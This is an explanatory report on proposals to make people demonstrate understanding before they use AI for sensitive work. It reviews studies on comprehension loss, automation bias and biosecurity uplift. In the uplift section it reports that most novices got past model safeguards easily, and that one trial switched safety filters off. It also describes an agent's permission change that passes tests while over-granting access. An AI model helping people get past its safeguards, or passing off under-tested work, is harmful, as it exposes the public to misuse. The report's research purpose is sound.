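# Requiring People to Show They Understand Sensitive Work Before Doing It with AI

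## What does it mean to require understanding, not just a finished task?

An understanding requirement bars a person from starting, approving or continuing a task until they have shown that they understand it. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed such rules for work done with artificial intelligence. They argue that AI systems now write working software, analyse data and draft plans for people who could not have done the work themselves, so a finished task no longer shows that the person responsible for it understands it.

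Suppose a hospital engineer maintains the code that decides who may read patient records. The hospital wants ward pharmacists to see the medication charts of patients on their ward, and the engineer gives the job to an AI agent, a program that edits files and runs commands by itself. The agent rewrites the permission code, and the tests pass: a pharmacist on the ward can open the chart and a receptionist cannot. But the engineer cannot say why the change works. The agent may have written a narrow new rule, or it may have given pharmacists every permission that nurses have, including access to psychiatric notes. The tests would pass in both cases because nobody wrote one to check for that extra access.

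Changing this code is a sensitive task, meaning that a mistake or misuse could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. The hospital can correct the code in minutes, but people will still remember what they have read. Planning an experiment with a dangerous pathogen and training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, are sensitive for the same reason. Writing a script to rename holiday photographs is not sensitive, because a mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm.

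Engineers in this position are easy to find. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build coding agents, teams knowingly put off understanding generated code as long as the code ran. "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward," one participant said. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who added AI-written code to their projects without knowing why it worked. One of them later wanted to change the code and struggled with even its simplest syntax. These are self-reports, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that programmers copied solutions they did not understand from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow long before they had agents.

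### What counts as understanding

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) starts from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding. For Elgin, to understand a topic is to be committed to "a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information" about it. The information must rest on fact, respond to reasons and evidence, and let the person draw nontrivial inferences, argue, and perhaps act.

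In the hospital, connected information means that the engineer knows how the new rule relates to the list of staff roles, the ward roster and the older rules that the agent left alone. Grounding in fact rules out an engineer whose account of the code is coherent but wrong. Inference and action are needed when someone asks a question that no document answers, such as what a pharmacist can open after moving to another ward at midnight. Elgin calls this "an adeptness in using the information one has". In *True Enough*, his review of her book of the same name, de Regt (2018) reads this phrase as making understanding a kind of know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

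Elgin accepts simplifications that are true enough for the purpose at hand. Astronomers who calculate orbits, for example, may treat planets as points. The engineer may likewise treat the database as a box that returns the right rows, as long as the permission change does not depend on how it does so. How much a person must understand therefore depends on the task and on their part in it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who use AI must understand at least enough for their oversight of it to be real, and they call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. On their account, a software developer need not memorise syntax, but must be able to reason about the conditions that always have to hold, the ways the system can fail, and the intent behind its design.

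One person doesn't have to understand everything. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* says that software development has always depended on a team's shared understanding. Barrett and colleagues allow a decision-maker to rely on others for parts of a case if the decision-maker understands what role those parts play and can defend trusting the people who produced them.

A few philosophers hold that understanding involves no abilities beyond those of ordinary knowledge. This matters little for a rule, because an examiner can test for an ability whatever it is called. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can understand a thing without being able to put it into words, and that question is harder for a rule to avoid. If they can, an oral examination might fail an engineer who would spot the faulty permission at once, and it might pass someone who merely talks well. This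 is a reason to ask for more than an explanation. Here, "demonstrated understanding" means evidence from the person that they can explain the work, predict its effects, find its faults and say when to stop. Barrett and colleagues use a similar list: reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. They devised tests for each ability but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

Understanding requires more than recall. An engineer who has memorised the agent's summary can report that "the change adds a ward check" without knowing what happens when the ward field is blank.

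Completing the task is not enough to show understanding either. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and developers small programming tasks in Java. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. People programmed significantly faster with the chatbot, but on average they found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves, and finished the search 20% faster. These gaps are modest, and each task involved only a single function. But comprehension fell significantly among participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. Using AI did not reduce everyone's understanding, but an assessor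 cannot tell from a working program which kind of user produced it.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) reports something similar from a programming course in which an automated examiner questioned each student about their own code for 16 minutes. Students' exam scores were unrelated to the quality of the code they had handed in, but correlated with their standing across the whole degree. The researchers have not yet compared the automated examiner with human examiners.

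The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable guide. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to de Regt. The same entry cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gains lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly mistaken. Having to explain something seems to reduce this confidence. In three experiments reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, afterwards said they knew less about very different things, such as how snow forms. Because people's estimates of their own knowledge can shift like this, ticking "I understand this change" on a form is poor evidence that someone understands it.

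### What the requirement is for

Its supporters have three purposes in mind, and they do not always call for the same test.

Most of the software literature is about catching mistakes. An engineer who understands the permission change may notice before release that it opens the psychiatric notes. Understanding also matters after something has gone wrong. If a pharmacist rings to say that she can read files she should not see, the engineer has to work out quickly which assumption failed and whether to shut off access for the whole hospital. Lin and colleagues argue that AI assistance hides a lack of understanding during ordinary operation and that an anomaly then exposes it all at once. They base this on earlier research on automation and ran no experiment of their own. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), written by practitioners, gives a compatible account, in which a loss of understanding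 can go unnoticed while the code works, the tests pass and the features ship.

Requiring understanding can also serve a different aim, which is to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. The concern is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. If people must show that they have mastered a hazardous laboratory procedure before an AI system will help them with it, those who were relying on the AI for that mastery will not get help. But a skilled person with bad intentions would still pass, because knowledge is not evidence of good intentions. The experiments with programmers cannot establish how well such a filter would work, because their participants had no wish to do harm.

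The remaining purpose is to make responsibility fair. When the hospital's records leak, someone will trace the leak to the engineer who approved the change. Lin and colleagues object that a person who could not have detected the fault is there only to take the blame. They want accountability to rest with whoever has the power to verify and intervene. If a job makes it impossible for anyone to understand what they sign, they would have the institution redesign the work, narrow the person's role, or move the responsibility to someone able to carry it. A requirement made for this purpose therefore binds the employer too. A hospital that expects its engineer to sign forty AI-written changes a day cannot fairly blame the engineer when one of them causes a leak.

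Programmers who review such changes seem to share some of the concern. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), unclear ownership became a more frequent reason to pause the review of AI-written code, and reviewers gave higher priority to explicit statements of who owned the change. The paper interprets this as a desire for evidence that somebody has accepted responsibility, beyond a name on the submission. The survey asked reviewers what they valued but did not follow the code to see whether changes with unclear ownership did worse.

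### When to check

An organisation can check understanding before giving a person access to a tool, before the person uses a particular output, or afterwards, on a sample of completed work.

A check before access works like a driving test. The hospital tests its engineers on the permission system, and only those who pass may set an agent to work on it. Lin and colleagues want institutions to specify the reasoning a person must demonstrate before taking on formal oversight, and to have people demonstrate it again from time to time because they think the skill fades. Passing is evidence that an engineer is generally competent, but not that they have looked at Tuesday's change.

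Requiring understanding means asking people to explain a change before it goes live. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* recommends that developers state in their own words what a change does and why they chose this approach before they merge it into the shared code. If they cannot, the reviewer should treat the missing explanation as a gap to close, not as grounds for rejecting the change. Software can also enforce this check. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes the Explanation Gate, which blocks AI-written code until the user explains it adequately. The check interrupts work at every change that triggers it, and people who face the same question many times a day tend to develop a stock answer.

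Checking a sample of completed work interrupts people far less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for AI laboratories, with independent oral examinations of the people responsible for a piece of research and a pause if they fail. Staff do not know in advance which work the auditors will pick, so they have a reason to understand all of it. But by the time an auditor reached the hospital's permission change, pharmacists might have been reading psychiatric notes for a month. Sampling is better suited to detecting a decline in understanding across an organisation than to stopping one bad change.

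### Safeguards that resemble it

Identity checks establish who a person is, whom they work for and what credentials they hold. Verified access gives restricted AI capabilities only to users who have passed these checks. The hospital engineer would pass all of them. Unlike a knowledge test, though, identity checks make it possible to trace a user afterwards.

Most users of AI agents encounter approval by clicking as their safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, who get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic cites the figure in support of a product that removes most of the clicking, and it grants that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine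 commands, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. Still, clicking takes the same effort whether or not the user understands the command, so a click cannot show that they do. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval of AI-written work without comprehension "meaningless".

General AI literacy training teaches people how AI systems behave and where they tend to fail. The engineer may have taken such a course and know that language models make confident errors. But to find this error, the engineer needs to know how staff roles pass permissions to one another in this hospital's software, and no general course covers that. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that when training makes people familiar with an AI tool's interface, that familiarity does not improve their reasoning about the field.

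An AI's explanations are harder to separate from understanding, because a good explanation is what a learner needs. Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Those who think it is possible add that the listener must already have the right concepts. If so, the agent's explanation of its change would be very useful to an engineer who knows access control but of little use to one who doesn't. Research on learning gives another reason for caution. *ExplainRoute* (2026), a paper on programming tutors, summarizes earlier studies as finding that people gain understanding by producing an explanation, not merely by reading a correct one.

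People can still use AI to study the work. Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* describe AI as both a cause of lost understanding and a way to recover it. The problem arises when an organisation accepts the AI's explanation as evidence of what the person knows. An unaided check, a test of understanding that a person takes without AI help with the answers, is meant to prevent this. For example, the engineer can spend an afternoon asking the agent about the permission code, but must then answer a colleague's question about what a pharmacist with no ward can open, with the chat window closed.

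## What goes wrong when people use AI for work they do not understand?

The safety argument for an understanding requirement depends on the assumptions that AI lets people do well at work they understand poorly, and that their poor understanding then leads to harm because they miss faults or cannot cope when something breaks. Researchers have run a good number of randomized trials since 2025 on what people know after working with AI, but have done much less research on whether people who know more catch more of the AI's mistakes.

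### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for code that does several things at once. All of them used Python every week, and none had used Trio. One program had to keep a timer running alongside other functions, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones. A random half got a chatbot that could see their code and would write the complete answer on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes to write the programs, then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Its 14 questions asked them to find errors, read code and explain concepts, because Shen and Tamkin think people need these skills to supervise AI-written code.

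The programmers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance. All of them completed both programs, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time. Some chatbot users saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

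The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because the people without AI had more practice. They typically ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the chatbot users, and had to fix them themselves.

Participants without the chatbot scored higher on average at every level of programming experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The subgroups are small, with only four people at the least experienced level. Everyone was also a beginner at Trio, so the experiment covers experienced programmers learning something new, not experts using AI for work they already know.

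Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by how they had worked.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
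| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then let it take over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people in the first and fourth rows produced their programs in almost the same way, but those who then asked about the code scored more than twice as high. However, this compares only two people with four. Participants also chose their own approach, so the better programmers may just have asked better questions, and Anthropic warns against inferring cause and effect from the pattern. Retyping the chatbot's code by hand did not seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it in.

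The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight after the task, so Shen and Tamkin measured what people had learned that day. They cannot say whether regular use of AI makes someone a worse engineer over several years. They paid participants a flat fee, and none of them needed Trio for their job. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and only responded to typed questions. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents which write and run code by themselves would leave people knowing even less, which is plausible, but they did not test any.

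### Trials outside programming

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial in high-school mathematics, in which about a thousand students practised with or without GPT-4. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) ranks this trial among the strongest evidence on the subject. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, but then did 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used the same model, which had been instructed to give hints instead of solutions. These students did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had practised without AI.

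In a smaller trial that Fan also reviews, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who studied traditionally. This is one of the few results to show a loss lasting more than a few days.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own and gave up more often after only ten to fifteen minutes of using AI. In their first experiment, people worked through twelve fraction problems, and some had a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more of them, although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

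Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the chatbot, so more of them may have remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

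The loss in this second experiment was mostly among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had a chatbot. The few who ignored the chatbot did best, solving 89%. They had no more practice than the people without a chatbot, which suggests that people with more skill or determination chose not to use it.

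Other trials found no loss of understanding. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to play an employee who uses several documents to work out what has gone wrong in a business and then writes back to the boss. Participants with a chatbot wrote much better replies. Immediately afterwards, they had to state the root cause and recall details of the case without the chatbot. They did no worse than people who had worked alone, and those with less education did slightly better (0.17 standard deviations).

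*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a clearer gain. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. Those with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the advantage persisted a week later. Fan reports that the advantage came mostly from students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had used AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

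Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles, some with a simulated AI that revealed the correct position of one object at each request. In a final round without help, all the groups were equally accurate, but people who had paid little for each request took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had never had help. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (rojasc), a semester-long experiment, found no significant difference in supervised exams between students with and without AI access, but with only 57 students, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

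Fan concludes that the effect of AI on unaided ability ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that it tends to be more positive when people do more of the thinking themselves. Two studies fit this pattern. In the logic puzzle study, Wu and colleagues found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. The number of requests made no difference after controlling for that share. In a three-month study of chess clubs, players who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while players whose tutor decided when to help improved by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

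But experimenters have only assigned people to different tools, not to think more or less, so a trait such as motivation could still explain part of the pattern. Small samples are a more general weakness of the research. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power.

The case for an understanding requirement depends on whether an employer can judge what people know from the work they produce with AI, not on whether AI makes people worse. Even the trials that found no loss give reason to doubt that employers can do this. Cruces and colleagues found that people who leaned heavily on the chatbot wrote strong replies even when they put little effort into the task, but only those who also made an effort did substantially better afterwards. An employer reading the replies would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.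 Wu and colleagues tried to predict how well people would solve puzzles alone from how well they had done while help was available. Their predictions were too high for people who had used the help and too low for those who had not.

Something similar seems to happen outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students began to spend less time on the problems that AI could solve most easily. Their scores rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised tests of what they remembered. Other changes in those years may have contributed. Anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that the students were learning more.

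### Why the missing understanding might matter

People worried about this long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plant operators who watched a machine run the process they used to run themselves. Designers automated the work because they considered people unreliable, yet they still expected the operator to take over when the machine failed. After months or years without practice, the operator would then face an unusual situation that required more skill than normal operation.

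Bainbridge thought that an operator's manual skill and working knowledge of a plant both fade with disuse. The first operators of automated plants could cope because they had once run the same process by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She therefore suggested that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators would get the least practice. Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that users of a more accurate model get fewer chances to practise finding its mistakes.

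Doctors who use AI may already be losing skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help qualified specialists spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the specialists found adenomas 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no later loss of skill.

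Lin and colleagues define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the minimum understanding needed for real oversight. They divide it into three capacities: verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness.

Verification is the ability to look for ways an output might be wrong, rather than only ask whether it sounds right. A doctor with this ability would find an error that an examiner had planted in a patient's chart.

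Reconstruction means rebuilding the reasoning behind a result under time pressure and without an AI summary. The hospital engineer would need to do this to find what caused a leak of psychiatric notes.

Boundary awareness is knowing when to stop. An AI system may recommend a treatment without any caveat when half the test results are missing. The doctor should notice what is missing and call in a colleague before going ahead.

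Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. An engineer might be excellent at tracing a leak and still approve a change that should not be released. If they are right, an examiner should require a pass in each capacity rather than add the marks together. But they have not measured the three capacities in anyone, or shown that people who have all three supervise AI better than people who lack one.

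Their boldest claim is that oversight holds up until people's understanding falls below some critical level, and then collapses. They illustrate this with a graph in which human understanding falls as people delegate more to AI, until it crosses a line into what they call "empty oversight". The graph has no units and is not based on data.

A single emergency often does end in clear success or failure, because the engineer either finds the failed assumption in time or does not. But different emergencies call for different knowledge, so someone who knows a little less would probably fail in a few more of them. Over many emergencies, that would look like a gradual decline in success as understanding falls. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how well many people understand similar systems, test them all on the same failures, and see whether success drops steeply at any particular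 score. The best place for a pass mark would be just above any steep drop, but if the decline is gradual, an organisation that sets a mark is deciding how much risk to accept.

### Does knowledge protect people from wrong advice?

Even someone who could find a mistake may not look for it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, and Lin and colleagues distinguish it from a lack of understanding. An engineer in a hurry may approve work with a fault they would have recognised after ten minutes' thought, while a more careful engineer may read every line but not know enough to see anything wrong. An exam would reveal the second engineer's lack of knowledge but not the first engineer's failure to check.

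Knowledge does not reliably protect people from bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

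Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They knew plenty about mammograms, so they must often have failed to use what they knew. The groups were small, and years in the job are only a rough measure of understanding. Still, this study is closer to the hospital engineer's situation than any of the learning trials, because the radiologists had to judge the AI's work rather than manage without it.

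*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* reports an experiment in which most novices with unrestricted AI failed a later repair task. It also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that found a similar problem among 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group. AI made the consultants faster and better at tasks within its abilities, but on work beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than colleagues without it. The consultants were capable and used to this sort of work, but they could not tell in advance which tasks AI could handle. The experiment compared groups, so it does not show whether the consultants who knew most about the problem were less likely to be misled.

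Knowledge can also make people too distrustful of AI. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes research led by Susanne Gaube in which this sometimes happened to people with long experience in a field. The same article reports a study by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, who asked people how they think when they use AI at work. People relied on AI more when they knew little about the subject or were short of time. Requiring an exam would not address the second cause, because passing it does not give people more time. However, Lee's study relied on participants' descriptions of their own thinking and did not check whether the AI had misled them.

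Temperament also seems to matter. Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 200 people wrong suggestions from a simulated AI and made some of them slow down before answering, for example with a timer or a checklist. Slowing people down did more to stop them from accepting the wrong suggestions than showing them the AI's explanations, and it worked best for people who already liked to think hard. A test of what people know about a system shows little about whether they enjoy thinking about it.

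Understanding is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for catching errors. The radiologists with the least experience still got one in five of the misleading cases right, and a receptionist who can suddenly open psychiatric notes will know that something is wrong without reading any code. An automated test can catch a fault that nobody on the team understands, if somebody thought to write it.

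The evidence best supports the more modest view that understanding improves people's chances of catching an error if they also have the time and inclination to look. Understanding probably matters most after a failure that nobody foresaw, when there is no test to consult and the AI itself may be what failed. Bainbridge and Lin et al. both emphasize this situation, but it is the one with the least evidence. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that none of the experiments it discusses brought people back after a delay to see whether they could check an AI's work. An engineer who passes an exam on the permission system has shown that they could find the extra access to psychiatric notes, but whether they look for it may depend on how many other changes they have to approve that afternoon.

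## Would a test of understanding keep dangerous help from people who mean harm?

None of the programmers, students or radiologists in those experiments wanted to hurt anyone. An organisation that requires people to show understanding before they use AI to work on dangerous pathogens or break into computer systems also has to deal with people who mean harm. The case for testing them draws on an older idea that the years it takes to become an expert have kept most people who would misuse the most destructive techniques from learning them.

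### Expertise as a barrier

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of the warning in Wired magazine in 2000. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. Joy feared that genetic engineering and other new technologies would require neither, so that knowledge alone would let an individual or small group cause a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up Joy's argument in a January 2026 essay, The Adolescence of Technology. He reasons that mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and that the two seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to make a biological weapon is probably a disciplined person with a doctorate and a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the patience to get that far. An AI system that could guide anyone through the work would give people with the motive the ability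 they lack.

Long training could protect the public in several ways. It takes years, and few people stay committed to an attack for that long. It builds manual skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. It surrounds the trainee with supervisors and colleagues who may notice something wrong. Amodei suggests it may also deter people with destructive motives. An exam might reproduce one of these effects without the others.

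The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, supports the point about manual skill better than the point about motives. The cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the cult as having "limited expertise" and expect AI to make similar groups far more dangerous. But a trained chemist led its work on sarin, and a former biology graduate student led its attempts at biological weapons, which are not known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that the cult found chemical weapons much more manageable than biological ones. Its scientists wanted to kill despite their education, and they still lacked some of the skills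 they needed.

The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades at the United States Army's main biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. If the Justice Department was right, the attacker had passed his profession's tests of knowledge, and professional supervision did not stop him.

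Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995, had a doctorate in mathematics. His degree probably taught him little about explosives, but it shows that an academic career does not screen out violent people. *Engineers of Jihad*, a 2016 book by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists.

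Amodei claims only that ability and motive rarely occur in the same person, and a handful of cases can neither refute nor confirm that. Very few biologists have carried out attacks, but very few people of any kind have attempted mass murder with a pathogen, and nobody knows how many trained people wanted to and gave up.

### Does AI lower the barrier?

Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that it did so because it could not rule out that the model would help a "novice terrorist". Two research groups have since published experiments on novices who used models from about that time. One group tested them at a computer and the other in a laboratory, and the results were very different.

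*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task under one condition. The problems came from eight sets and ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming jobs. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

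With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this does not mean that the novices had acquired an expert's command of the subject.

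The novices seem to have used much of the AI's knowledge without learning it. On several sets, AI systems working alone did better than novices working with them, and novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. People who improve in this way would do badly if they had to explain their answers without the AI. The companies' safeguards didn't slow the novices down much either, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them.

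The exception to this pattern was a set of problems for which participants received the scientific paper the task was based on. Those with AI scored 53%, and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the right paper removed most of AI's advantage. However, they had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less certain than the others.

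In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks modelled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

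Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Even that gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more AI users than internet-only users completed the step.

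The trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because so few people finished, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered people or helped them considerably.

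The two studies' results differ partly because they measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored answers, which an AI system can supply in full. In Hong's laboratory trial, participants still had to choose materials, handle them properly and notice when something was going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like.

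Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices could not tell when the AI was wrong. On one task, models often recommended incorrect materials. AI users submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right materials. Failing to spot a faulty answer protects the public when the user means harm, although it would endanger patients if the user were a hospital engineer.

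That protection may not last. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI now helps mainly with digital work and that physical skill remains a substantial barrier. But they also cite a later analysis arguing that researchers have overrated this barrier, and an experiment in which a laboratory robot followed AI-written instructions to assemble DNA correctly. Companies have released much stronger models since mid-2025. On the other hand, a real attacker would first have to build the kind of fully equipped laboratory that Hong's participants used.

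### Whom the test would stop

Suppose an AI company gives detailed help with dangerous viruses only to people who pass its virology exam. Suppose also that everyone who understands the subject passes and everyone else fails.

| | Means well | Means harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Skilled** | Passes after some delay | Passes |
| **Unskilled** | Fails and has to study first | Fails, and has to study, cheat or find help elsewhere |

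The exam is aimed at the person in the bottom right, Kaplan's novice terrorist. Such people exist. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using several companies' chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices. A determined novice could still cheat with AI or switch to a model without restrictions, but both take extra effort, and some people would give up.

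When a skilled person who means harm passes the exam, the result is correct, because the exam is designed to measure understanding. Harder questions would not help, because they would turn away well-meaning experts along with malicious ones.

The exam would also turn away many more harmless people than dangerous ones. In an invented example, 2,000 of 10,000 applicants are unskilled. Ten applicants mean harm, and eight of those ten are unskilled. A perfect exam would stop the eight, along with 1,992 people who only wanted to learn, and would admit the other two. If each of those two could do four times as much damage as each of the eight, the exam would remove only half of the danger. Nobody knows the real numbers, but well-meaning applicants will outnumber malicious ones in any realistic version.

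Stopping well-meaning learners does have some value. Zhang and colleagues point out that AI could also lead to harm from people who mean well but take too little care. An exam tests roughly the right thing for preventing such accidents, since a student who fails a question about containment should not yet start working with a pathogen.

How well a knowledge test would prevent deliberate harm depends largely on who gains most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who have studied some biology at university may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Experts would mainly gain speed and help with problems. No experiment has yet compared all these groups directly. If Chan and colleagues are right, a knowledge test would exclude complete novices, who can do least with AI, and still admit some of the people who can do most with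 it.

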